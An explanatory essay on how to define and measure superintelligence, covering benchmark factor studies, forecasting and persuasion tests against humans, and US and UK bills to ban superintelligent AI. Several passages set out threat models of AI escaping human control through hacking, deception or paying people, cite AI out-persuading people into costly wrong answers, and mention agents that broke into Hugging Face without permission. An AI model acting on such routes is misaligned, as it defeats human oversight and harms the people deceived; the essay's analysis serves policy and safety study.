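Hoel argues for trade-offs using the mathematical "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready. These show that if one method does better than another on some problems, it does worse on the rest, so the two perform equally well over all possible problems. Suppose a program sees the digits 0, 0, 0 and has to guess whether the next is 0 or 1. If both are equally likely, either guess will be right half the time, however intelligent the program is.

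In the real world, however, the past is a guide to the future. Legg and Hutter's weights build in the same assumption, which is why their measure can have a best agent. Hoel accepts that the theorems cover all possible problems, including ones nobody will ever meet, and relies instead on a looser principle. No organism could withstand heat better than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, multiply faster than other bacteria and also hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel thinks a superintelligence that excels at everything is just as impossible.

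A reader of the essay gave what seems the right answer, that the theorems don't prevent people from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. There may be a limit beyond which every gain on some problems brings a loss on others, but people could be far below it. Similarly, the speed of light limits how fast a machine can travel, but machines can still go much faster than people. Hoel has since added that single AI systems now do well at many tasks. He expects to see AI with general abilities equal to a human's, but still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

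### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose abandoning the sequence from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI's "strange", meaning that AI combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. Image classifiers, for example, recognise objects under many conditions, but changes too small for a person to notice can make them misidentify a picture. Later experiments suggested that the classifiers were responding consistently to features people can't see. Optical illusions fool people too, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

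So neither a ridiculous mistake nor a high IQ score shows how capable a system is overall, though people arguing about AI often infer general weakness from the first and general strength from the second.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for AI that far exceeds people in some abilities and falls well short in others. Schneider warns that people who expect AI to become humanlike first and superhuman later could be caught off guard, because a savant system may never pass through a humanlike stage. This criticism of the single scale makes AI look more dangerous, whereas Kelly and Hoel use similar criticisms to argue that the danger is exaggerated.

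### The evidence for a general factor

Whether general intelligence is real is partly a statistical question. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers measure this by finding the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between people. This combination, called the general factor or *g*, typically captures 40 to 60 per cent of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). It also predicts job performance, education and health, and different sets of tests give nearly the same factor.

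If every pair among *n* tests has the same correlation *r*, the share that the factor captures is

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With twelve tests and a correlation of 0.4, the share is 45 per cent. It rises to about 82 per cent with a correlation of 0.8 and falls to 8 per cent with no correlation. A large share therefore means that scores rise and fall together, but it doesn't identify the cause. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern can arise without a single underlying ability if each test draws on many small mental processes and the tests share some of them. The pattern could also arise because abilities help one another grow, as reading helps a child learn history.

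Researchers have since applied the same methods to AI models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Most later studies found one dominant factor. They include Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*

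| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation the largest factor captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different methods. Zhu's 96 also include some models more than once, at different settings for reasoning time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives a lower figure, about half, for a broader and patchier set of benchmarks. Still, the general factor in AI models looks at least as strong as the one in people.

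Part of the reason is that newer models are better at nearly everything. If we tested children aged 5 to 15 on vocabulary, arithmetic and sprinting, a single factor, mostly age, would capture most of the variation. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the main factor. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Zhu estimated a fall of about 15 percentage points, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be zero. A strong factor therefore seems to remain without the trend.

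Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the remaining correlation between benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, performance on seemingly unrelated tasks depends on one underlying ability, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do everything and developers fund the work on each ability. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

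Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world. After the general factor, the next largest pattern separated out models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of them were versions of Anthropic's Claude, which the company had trained with a focus on such tasks. The weakness in mathematics didn't last, since a Claude model found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis about a year later. In a contingent world, one would expect weaknesses to go away when a developer works on them, which gives little reason to hope that AI will stay weak in some important area.

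One number also loses some information. Zhu hid each of four benchmarks based on paid work or practical computer tasks and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the others accounted for 77 per cent of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81 per cent, but the three factors' advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. Krakauer found signs that the general factor is weakening as developers specialise. Its share fell from 92 per cent among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent among the latest group, but that group contained only four models.

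All this supports using a single scale to compare AI models. Epoch AI publishes one, which puts GPT-5 at 150 and Claude Fable 5, released ten months later, at about 162. The same evidence gives much less support to a scale that includes people. These factors come from comparing models that developers trained in similar ways on similar text, and the pattern may not hold for people, whose strengths and weaknesses have different causes. An AI could score far higher than every earlier model on the common factor and still be worse than a teenager at loading a dishwasher.

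### A score for each ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a standard theory from psychology to divide human thinking into ten abilities and scores AI out of ten on each, so a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
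| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 matched an educated adult in mathematics and writing but scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The project's website still used these two models as its examples in August 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to the best current systems. The scale also stops at the human level, so a model that proves famous conjectures can earn no more than ten points for mathematics, the same as one that has mastered school calculus. The table therefore shows AI's weaknesses much better than its strengths.

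Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving the ten abilities equal weight. A system that scored 90 per cent for speed would gain nine points towards AGI even if it could not remember anything from one day to the next. If storing memories counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to about 32.

Tests on real work also show uneven ability, though the results are changing fast. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, according to Anthropic's announcement of the model, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent. AI was still failing at most of these ordinary jobs in the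 month it proved the Riemann hypothesis. Even within the single game of Go, programs far stronger than any human have had weaknesses that an average player could exploit.

Uneven profiles like these make it hard to define "the moment AI reaches human level", because by 2026 AI had passed that level years earlier in some abilities and had not yet reached it in others. But the increase from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in thirteen months suggests that any particular weakness may not be permanent.

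### Dominance without a scale

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that intelligence isn't a single quantity. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, they argue that this is true of animal intelligence too, yet there is still a clear gap between people and chimpanzees. Human minds have many limitations, and a superintelligence could also have limitations and still be as far ahead of people as people are of chimpanzees.

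This reply rebuts Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, but it doesn't establish that such a gap will open or specify which abilities the gap would have to include. Felten's centre fielder example suggests one precise answer, dominance, where one side is at least as good in every ability and better in some.

GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 in the table from Hendrycks and colleagues, scoring higher in seven abilities and the same in the other three. It therefore ranks first under any weights that give some importance to at least one of the seven. Even if memory storage counted for half, to address Reynolds's objection, GPT-5 would still lead by about 32 to 15. The generalist and the chess specialist are each better at something, so either can rank first, depending on the weights. So the choice of weights affects the ranking only when neither system dominates.

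Saying that one agent dominates another makes sense only for a limited list of tasks, such as those that matter to people. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments, so even the best imaginable AI wouldn't dominate a worm. If two agents ever act differently, someone can design an environment that leads up to that point, then rewards one agent's choice forever and never rewards the other's.

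A longer list of domains also makes an AI less likely to be ahead in all of them. Suppose an AI has a 99.9 per cent chance of being ahead in each domain, independently of the others. With 20 domains, its chance of being ahead in all of them is 98 per cent. If we divide the same activities into 1,000 narrower domains, the chance falls to 37 per cent. Definitions of superintelligence usually require an AI to be ahead in "virtually all" domains, which allows a few exceptions, but they don't specify how many or how finely to divide the domains.

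A more serious drawback is that an AI could become dangerous before it dominates people, because dominance requires even its weakest ability to catch up, while a few of its strongest may be enough to make it dangerous. Suppose, with invented dates, that AI overtakes the best human teams at breaking into computers in 2028, at deception in 2029, at running large organisations in 2031 and at skilled manual work in 2045. If the first three abilities are enough to escape human control, people could lose control in 2031, fourteen years before AI achieves dominance.

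Nobody knows which abilities would be enough to make an AI uncontrollable. An AI that couldn't repair a power station would still need people to keep its computers running, so manual skill may be one of the necessary abilities, in which case AI would become uncontrollable later. Or the AI might pay people to do the repairs or deceive them into doing them.

Felten expects machines to surpass people gradually, in more and more dimensions, not all at once. The evidence so far fits that expectation, but it doesn't rule out sharp changes in particular abilities, some of which could matter a great deal for control. A threshold tied to one ability, as Anthropic's is to the speed of AI research, doesn't require an overall score, and AI could cross it before becoming good at everything else.

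## Forecasting and persuasion: is there a ceiling on what AI can do better than people?

An AI could escape human control by being far ahead in a few abilities, even if it were weak in others. Two candidates are forecasting and persuasion, since an AI that could foresee its opponents' moves and talk anyone into anything would have little need for weapons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at either. If they are right, AI could surpass humanity in many other ways without gaining control over it.

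### Power rather than intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor think debates about superintelligence should focus on power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, rather than on intelligence. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they distinguish power from capability, which is what a system can do, and say that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have clouded people's reasoning. An extremely capable AI can still have little power if people limit what it may do.

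Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people's abilities grow with their tools, including AI. They therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. They expect people and organisations to stay in charge, and people to spend more of their work directing and checking AI.

This works as long as the AI does what its users ask. A chess player who copies an engine's moves is as strong as the engine. But a company whose AI agents are working against it can't count their abilities as its own, and has to rely on its staff and any other AI systems it can trust. Capable AIs can also gain power without anyone's permission, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, makes a related objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes that people can rely on controlling AI without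 also aligning it.

### Why an ability might have a ceiling

Even if AI is disloyal, it might not be able to get far ahead of people in the abilities that matter. Chess engines are so much better than people because people are bad at calculating long sequences of moves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real-world tasks to be like chess in this way. In many tasks, chance limits how well anyone can do, and they think people are already close to that limit. They call the error that chance makes unavoidable "irreducible error".

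*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes their two concrete predictions. One is that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. The other is the same prediction for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

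The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score:

(p − x)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event an 80 per cent chance and another gives it 60 per cent. They score 0.04 and 0.16 if it happens, and 0.64 and 0.36 if it doesn't. Anyone can score 0.25 by always answering 50 per cent.

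If the true chance of the event is q, a forecaster who answers p can expect a score of

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Even a perfect forecaster cannot eliminate the first part of the error. For an event with a true chance of 70 per cent, a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.21, only 0.01 better than the 0.22 expected by someone who answers 60 per cent. This illustrates the argument for a ceiling, but the argument has a weakness, because the "true chance" depends on what a forecaster could know. An election may be a toss-up to someone who reads the published polls and fairly predictable to someone who has read every local newspaper. An AI that reads far more than people can may therefore have a higher ceiling than they do.

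In forecasting, AI could match skilled individuals, beat the best human teams, or pull far ahead of everyone. The prediction allows for the first outcome, but a clear and lasting win over the best teams would refute it. Only a very large lead would give AI an advantage like the one engines have in chess.

### AI against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Epoch AI points out that models can't have seen the answers in training, because the questions are about future events. Half the questions come from databases of things like share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In October 2025 superforecasters did better than the model GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a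 review of research by the forecasting website Metaculus. If a forecaster always stated the same confidence and was right exactly that often, those scores would correspond to being right roughly 91 and 89 per cent of the time.

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Seventeen submissions were ahead in early results on the database questions, where looking up a lot of data helps.

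The human forecasts in this comparison are out of date. Superforecasters made them in 2024, on a sample of 200 questions, and the institute uses statistics to estimate how the same people would have done on later ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but it is right that individuals are a weaker test of AI than teams.

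ForecastBench also shows forecasters the current market price for market questions, and a system can do well by copying it. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any forecaster had done better than the price. By 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse, and none had demonstrably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. So on these questions, neither the best AI nor the superforecasters have a proven advantage over the crowd of people and bots who set the price.

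Metaculus has more recent human forecasts. In each tournament it compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros, whose answers the bots can't see. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. The bots would score −20 if they gave 50 per cent to something that happened and the Pros gave it 61 per cent.

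| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Metaculus found that the Pros did better on 64 per cent of the 99 questions in the spring comparison, but the bots' wins were often larger. Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in spring. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that only four did in summer. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than a team of the top ten.

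Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions. In spring, people took the first two places and a bot came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first. De Neufville, who works with a company that builds these bots, still considers such contests closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head competitions. Astral Codex Ten adds that every forecasting contest involves a lot of luck.

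AI has clearly caught up with most skilled individuals. It is also about level with Metaculus's team of Pros, though that team's forecast is an average of individual forecasts, and people who worked closely together might do better. There is no good evidence yet that AI beats the best human teams. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) treats the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as false or soon to be false. For forecasting this is premature, because being about level with the Pros doesn't show that AI can meaningfully outperform people.

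### How much room is left at the top?

The bots improved so much between 2025 and 2026 that they might soon overtake the Pros, unless the Pros are already near the limit of how accurate forecasts can be. Daniel Reeves thinks they may be. He co-wrote a 2010 study that found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent for American football games and 6 per cent for films' box office takings. If a whole market of bettors improves so little on a simple model, perhaps not much further improvement is possible.

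Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* argues that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Always answering 50 per cent gives a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. The best forecasts improve on that by about 0.04 for football and 0.13 for Metaculus's questions. The Pros' score on Metaculus is therefore about 0.12, and nobody knows how much of that remaining error is due to chance.

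Alexander uses earlier advances, such as the gap between top chess players and engines, to estimate how much AI could improve on human forecasting. If a prediction market gives a 50 per cent chance to something that will happen, Alexander estimates that the best possible AI would give it 54 to 62 per cent on average. Alexander admits that the arithmetic is rough, and puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters at about 70 per cent. Still, an AI that gives 62 per cent when the market gives 50 is much less frightening than one that knows what will happen.

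Brier scores are also a poor measure of how well someone forecasts rare disasters. Giving a 1 per cent chance to an event when the true chance is 0.1 per cent worsens the expected score by less than 0.0001 points, while answering 50 per cent when the truth is 54 worsens it by about 20 times as much. *Automated Oracle* makes the general point that forecasters gain little in score from getting small risks right. But a tenfold mistake about the chance of a war could matter more than a hundred slightly better guesses about elections. Two forecasters with the same score may therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to someone planning to take power or to prevent others from taking it.

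Such a planner would also need to know what would happen after each possible action. These conditional questions are harder for AI than ordinary ones. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at them about a year earlier, and that experts still think it trails the best superforecasters. The institute is now testing AI on a computer strategy game because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real election.

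Both people and AI have been especially bad at forecasting AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. It solved one within months. Governments that wait for forecasters to warn them of dangerous AI may therefore get the warning late.

### Can AI talk people into anything?

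Persuasion is harder to test, because researchers can't ethically talk volunteers into ruining themselves. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) tested something close to the prediction on a small scale, in an experiment with 1,242 Americans. Some participants took a quiz and could earn a bonus for correct answers. During the quiz, either another participant or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet chatted with them and tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding.

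When Claude argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 46 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent when a person argued for it. A wrong answer could cost them money, so Claude was better than people at getting them to act against their own interest. But its advantage shrank as the quiz went on. The human persuaders were also ordinary participants, while the prediction is about trained persuaders.

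In other comparisons, AI has a smaller lead or none. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political views, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64 per cent of the cases where the two weren't equally persuasive. Without those facts, it did about as well as people. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and people.

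The largest experiment, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), had no human persuaders, but its results are relevant to whether AI persuasion has a ceiling. Nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model with ten times as much computing power increased its effect by only about 1.6 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect more, by up to 51 per cent, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

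Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) compared AI indirectly with professional campaigners. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the estimated effect of television-style advertisements in the two previous elections. However, the participants had agreed to a conversation, and most voters will not agree to argue with a campaign's chatbot.

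AI can therefore match ordinary people at persuasion, and it beats them in some settings. These experiments didn't compare it with the best human teams, such as skilled fraudsters who work on one victim for months, so they don't test the prediction about trained people. They also give no sign that AI can talk any person into any belief or action. But most of the models were at least a year old by the end of 2026, and a short chat about politics is weak evidence of what an AI could do with someone who had trusted it for years.

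### When a small lead is enough

Even if an AI can do only slightly better than people on each attempt, it could still gain a lot of power, because small advantages compound. A trader who wins 54 per cent of even-money bets and stakes 8 per cent of their current money on each would typically have about 25 times as much after 1,000 bets. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Astral Codex Ten describes a founder whose AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money and others were building similar systems. Small advantages keep compounding only while opportunities remain and competitors haven't caught up.

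Speed also matters. One AI company's forecast took five minutes, cost $8, and came close to a human superforecaster's. De Neufville estimates that AI can do a week of a person's research in half an hour. An AI with no better judgment than the Pros could therefore examine thousands of plans while they examined one.

An AI trying to persuade many people may need to succeed only once. If it has a 1 per cent chance of getting any given employee to hand over a password, and the attempts are independent, it has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because one employee could report the approach and warn the others. Good reporting is therefore more valuable than training every employee to resist perfectly.

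Other abilities, such as hacking, may have much higher ceilings. A program either has a flaw or doesn't, and an attacker can test whether an exploit works. Chance matters little, so the ceiling argument hardly applies. The same is true of mathematics, where AI has already done things that no person had managed. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that defenders will use AI to find and repair the same flaws. That is plausible, but safety would then depend on how quickly people install the repairs, and an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw.

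Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that people competing with AI will have AI to help them. *AI Forecasting in 2026* describes an experiment with 991 people in which those with an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts that were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate. The Pros use language models too, which makes the bots' results look more impressive. If ten of the best human forecasters with AI tools are only level with bots working alone, people may already be adding little to the combination. They could still keep up by relying more on AI, but only if they could tell when its advice was honest. Experiments by Thomas Costello and colleagues (2026) with about 2,700 Americans give some reason for hope. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards could make people believe a conspiracy theory more strongly, but a later conversation that corrected the claims reversed the effect.

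### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

In September 2025 the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, renamed after the essay, published a guide that answers common misunderstandings and compares the essay's view with that of AI 2027. A book on the subject is in progress and planned for 2027.

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, accepted that AI makes some kinds of misuse more dangerous, but argued against restricting which models companies may release. They pointed out that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so the slow adoption they expect to protect jobs won't protect against misuse. They proposed spreading defences across society instead, and warned that if governments don't invest in these defences, they may be forced into harsher, less effective measures.

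The same month, in an article with three colleagues, they criticised Google's evidence that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916. But they agreed that agents can now work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. They do not appear to have revised their prediction about forecasting, and they have no need to as long as the best bots only match the Pros.

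## The bills to ban superintelligence: drawing a line in law

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spread defences across society than restrict which models companies may release. Some legislators want to ban the most powerful systems outright. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that, by September 2026, bills in both the United States and the United Kingdom sought to do this. A court that may send someone to prison for building a superintelligence needs a settled definition of the term, even though researchers can debate the subject without one.

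### The case for a threshold

Supporters of a ban can believe that intelligence grows gradually and still treat superintelligence as a distinct threshold. In his 2014 book, Bostrom described a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The abilities behind such a lead may grow smoothly, but the power to overcome all opposition is close to all-or-nothing, because people will either be able to stop the system or not.

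Chess ratings show how a gradual difference can have a sharp effect. If two players never draw, one with a 20-point Elo lead wins about 53 per cent of single games but 72 per cent of 101-game matches. With a 100-point lead, the figures are 64 per cent and 99.8 per cent. A long conflict could likewise turn a modest lead into near-certain victory.

These players start with equal forces, however, whereas people start with control of the power stations and data centres. In the odds games, the weaker side's extra pieces changed how large a lead the stronger side needed. Similarly, better-protected computers would raise the ability an AI would need to win. So there may well be a sharp threshold, but nobody could find it by testing the AI alone, because it also depends on people's defences.

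Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would be left to try again if an AI powerful enough to kill everyone went wrong. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that all the testing happens before AI could overpower people, and that the methods have to work on the first attempt once it can.

Carlsmith found in a 2024 essay on "first critical tries" that this idea covers several situations. A single AI might be able to take over alone, or a group might do so by coordinating. Many AIs might also seize power without a common plan, over a short or long period. The argument is weakest if this takes decades, because people could notice and respond to many smaller failures first. In the other cases, the argument is a strong reason to stop well short of the threshold, though it doesn't show where the threshold is.

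Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the British bill, told Parliament that a superintelligence would be "an entity in its own right" rather than a tool, and that it could improve itself, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). A system with all three abilities would be unlike other technology, but AI could gain them separately and by degrees, so they don't mark a single point at which a tool becomes something else.

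Another argument concerns what countries can agree on. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, Lord Hunt called for an international agreement on superintelligence, noting that governments had concluded nuclear and chemical weapons treaties in equally turbulent times (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Decades earlier, the economist Thomas Schelling had explained why such agreements are easier to reach when they rest on differences in kind rather than degree. Banning poison gas entirely is a simple rule, but allowing some would require everyone to agree on how much, where and in what circumstances.

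Hunt also cited the 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos. Mary Warnock's committee proposed it when scientists could keep embryos alive for only about two days, long before anyone could break it. The limit lasted for decades, partly because days are easy to count. In 2016 two laboratories kept embryos alive for almost 14 days, and in 2021 the main international society for stem cell research dropped its absolute ban on going further. A line drawn early can hold, but the pressure to move it grows once people can cross it. A line at superintelligence would face the same pressure and would be much harder to recognise.

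### Smarter than whom, and at what?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Hinton, Russell and more than 100,000 other people signed it. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

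"All humans" is ambiguous in the same way as Bostrom's definition, so the threshold could be AI that outperforms any individual human or AI that outperforms all humans collectively. This hardly matters for a petition, which is meant to win support for a law that somebody else will write.

A month earlier, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had introduced S. 2938, which would test advanced AI but not ban it. According to CongressDocket's summary, the bill defines artificial superintelligence by three features: it can operate autonomously for a long time, its cognitive performance is superhuman across domains, and it may be able to modify itself to get around human control. The definition is narrow because it requires all three, but no penalty depends on it. The duties instead apply to developers of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, who would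 have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. Developers who deployed a system without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

The department would use the tests to advise Congress on superintelligence and on possible forms of oversight, including nationalisation. Its first detailed recommendation would be due within 360 days. This approach postpones deciding where to draw a line until there is more evidence, which is sensible if the dangerous systems are some years away but risks acting too late if they are closer.

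Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate). Their definition of superintelligence changed between the bill's announcement and its introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they released on 3 September 2026, covered any system that can "match or exceed" people's mental abilities in a wide variety of areas, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most researchers call a system that matches people AGI, so under that definition the ban would have started well below superintelligence in the usual sense.

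Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as AGI. By this standard, Astra might already have been an illegal superintelligence when it was released.

The bill's sponsors introduced it on 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the new text as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Dropping "match" makes the definition harder to meet, but "human" could still mean a typical adult or the best expert. "Most" also depends on how one divides the domains. If an AI leads in six of ten domains, including mathematics, physics and programming, then merging those three into a single technical domain leaves it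 leading in only four of eight, which is not most.

Under a second test, which doesn't depend on such counting, the bill also bans any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The September summary had included overthrowing or undermining the US government as a form of disempowerment, which is a much lower bar than defeating everyone on Earth.

The British bill, written by the campaign group ControlAI, defines superintelligence without mentioning intelligence. The draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines it as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Pinsent Masons quotes almost the same wording from the bill that Sobel introduced.

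This definition is in terms of control, so it avoids the dispute about whether intelligence can be measured on a single scale. It also makes a system's classification depend on the defenders, so an unchanged system could cease to be a superintelligence if the authorities got better at stopping AI.

| Text | Whom the AI is compared with | On what tasks | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
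| Statement on Superintelligence | "All humans" | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Nobody named; scientific consensus and public support would be needed to lift the ban | A call for a ban, with no legal force |
| S. 2938 (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Humans, unspecified | Cognitive tasks across domains, plus long autonomous work and possible self-modification | The Department of Energy tests and advises; Congress chooses the response | Compulsory testing above 10²⁶ operations, and daily fines |
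| S. 5493 (Sanders and Casar) | Humans, unspecified; in the second test, humanity as a whole | Most domains or tasks; or destroying or disempowering humanity | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, and the courts | A permanent ban, with up to 20 years in prison |
| UK bill (Sobel) | The armed forces, government, intelligence services and police | Overcoming them, with serious damage to national security | Courts; a minister specifies the warning signs | A ban, with up to life in prison |

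### Three systems under the four definitions

A current frontier model is not a superintelligence under the 2025 statement. Claude Fable 5.2 still fails most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so it doesn't outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It probably falls outside the definition in S. 2938 for the same reason. Under S. 5493 the answer depends on what "human" means, since today's best models probably beat a typical adult at most written tasks but don't beat the best expert in each field. The British definition probably excludes today's models too. They can break into some computers, but nobody has shown that one could seriously damage national security by defeating the police or the army.

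AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a useful test of the four definitions. Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords that it counts as narrow superintelligence in a Google DeepMind classification that separates AI for a single application from general AI. The four definitions rightly exclude it, because predicting protein shapes gives a program no power to resist its owners.

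A system that could only break into computers would be harder to classify. It would not beat people in most domains, so it would not be a superintelligence under the first test in S. 5493. But it could be one under the British bill if it could shut down the armed forces' communications. Calling such a narrow system a superintelligence looks odd, but it seems sensible as a safety rule because a few strong abilities may be enough to escape control.

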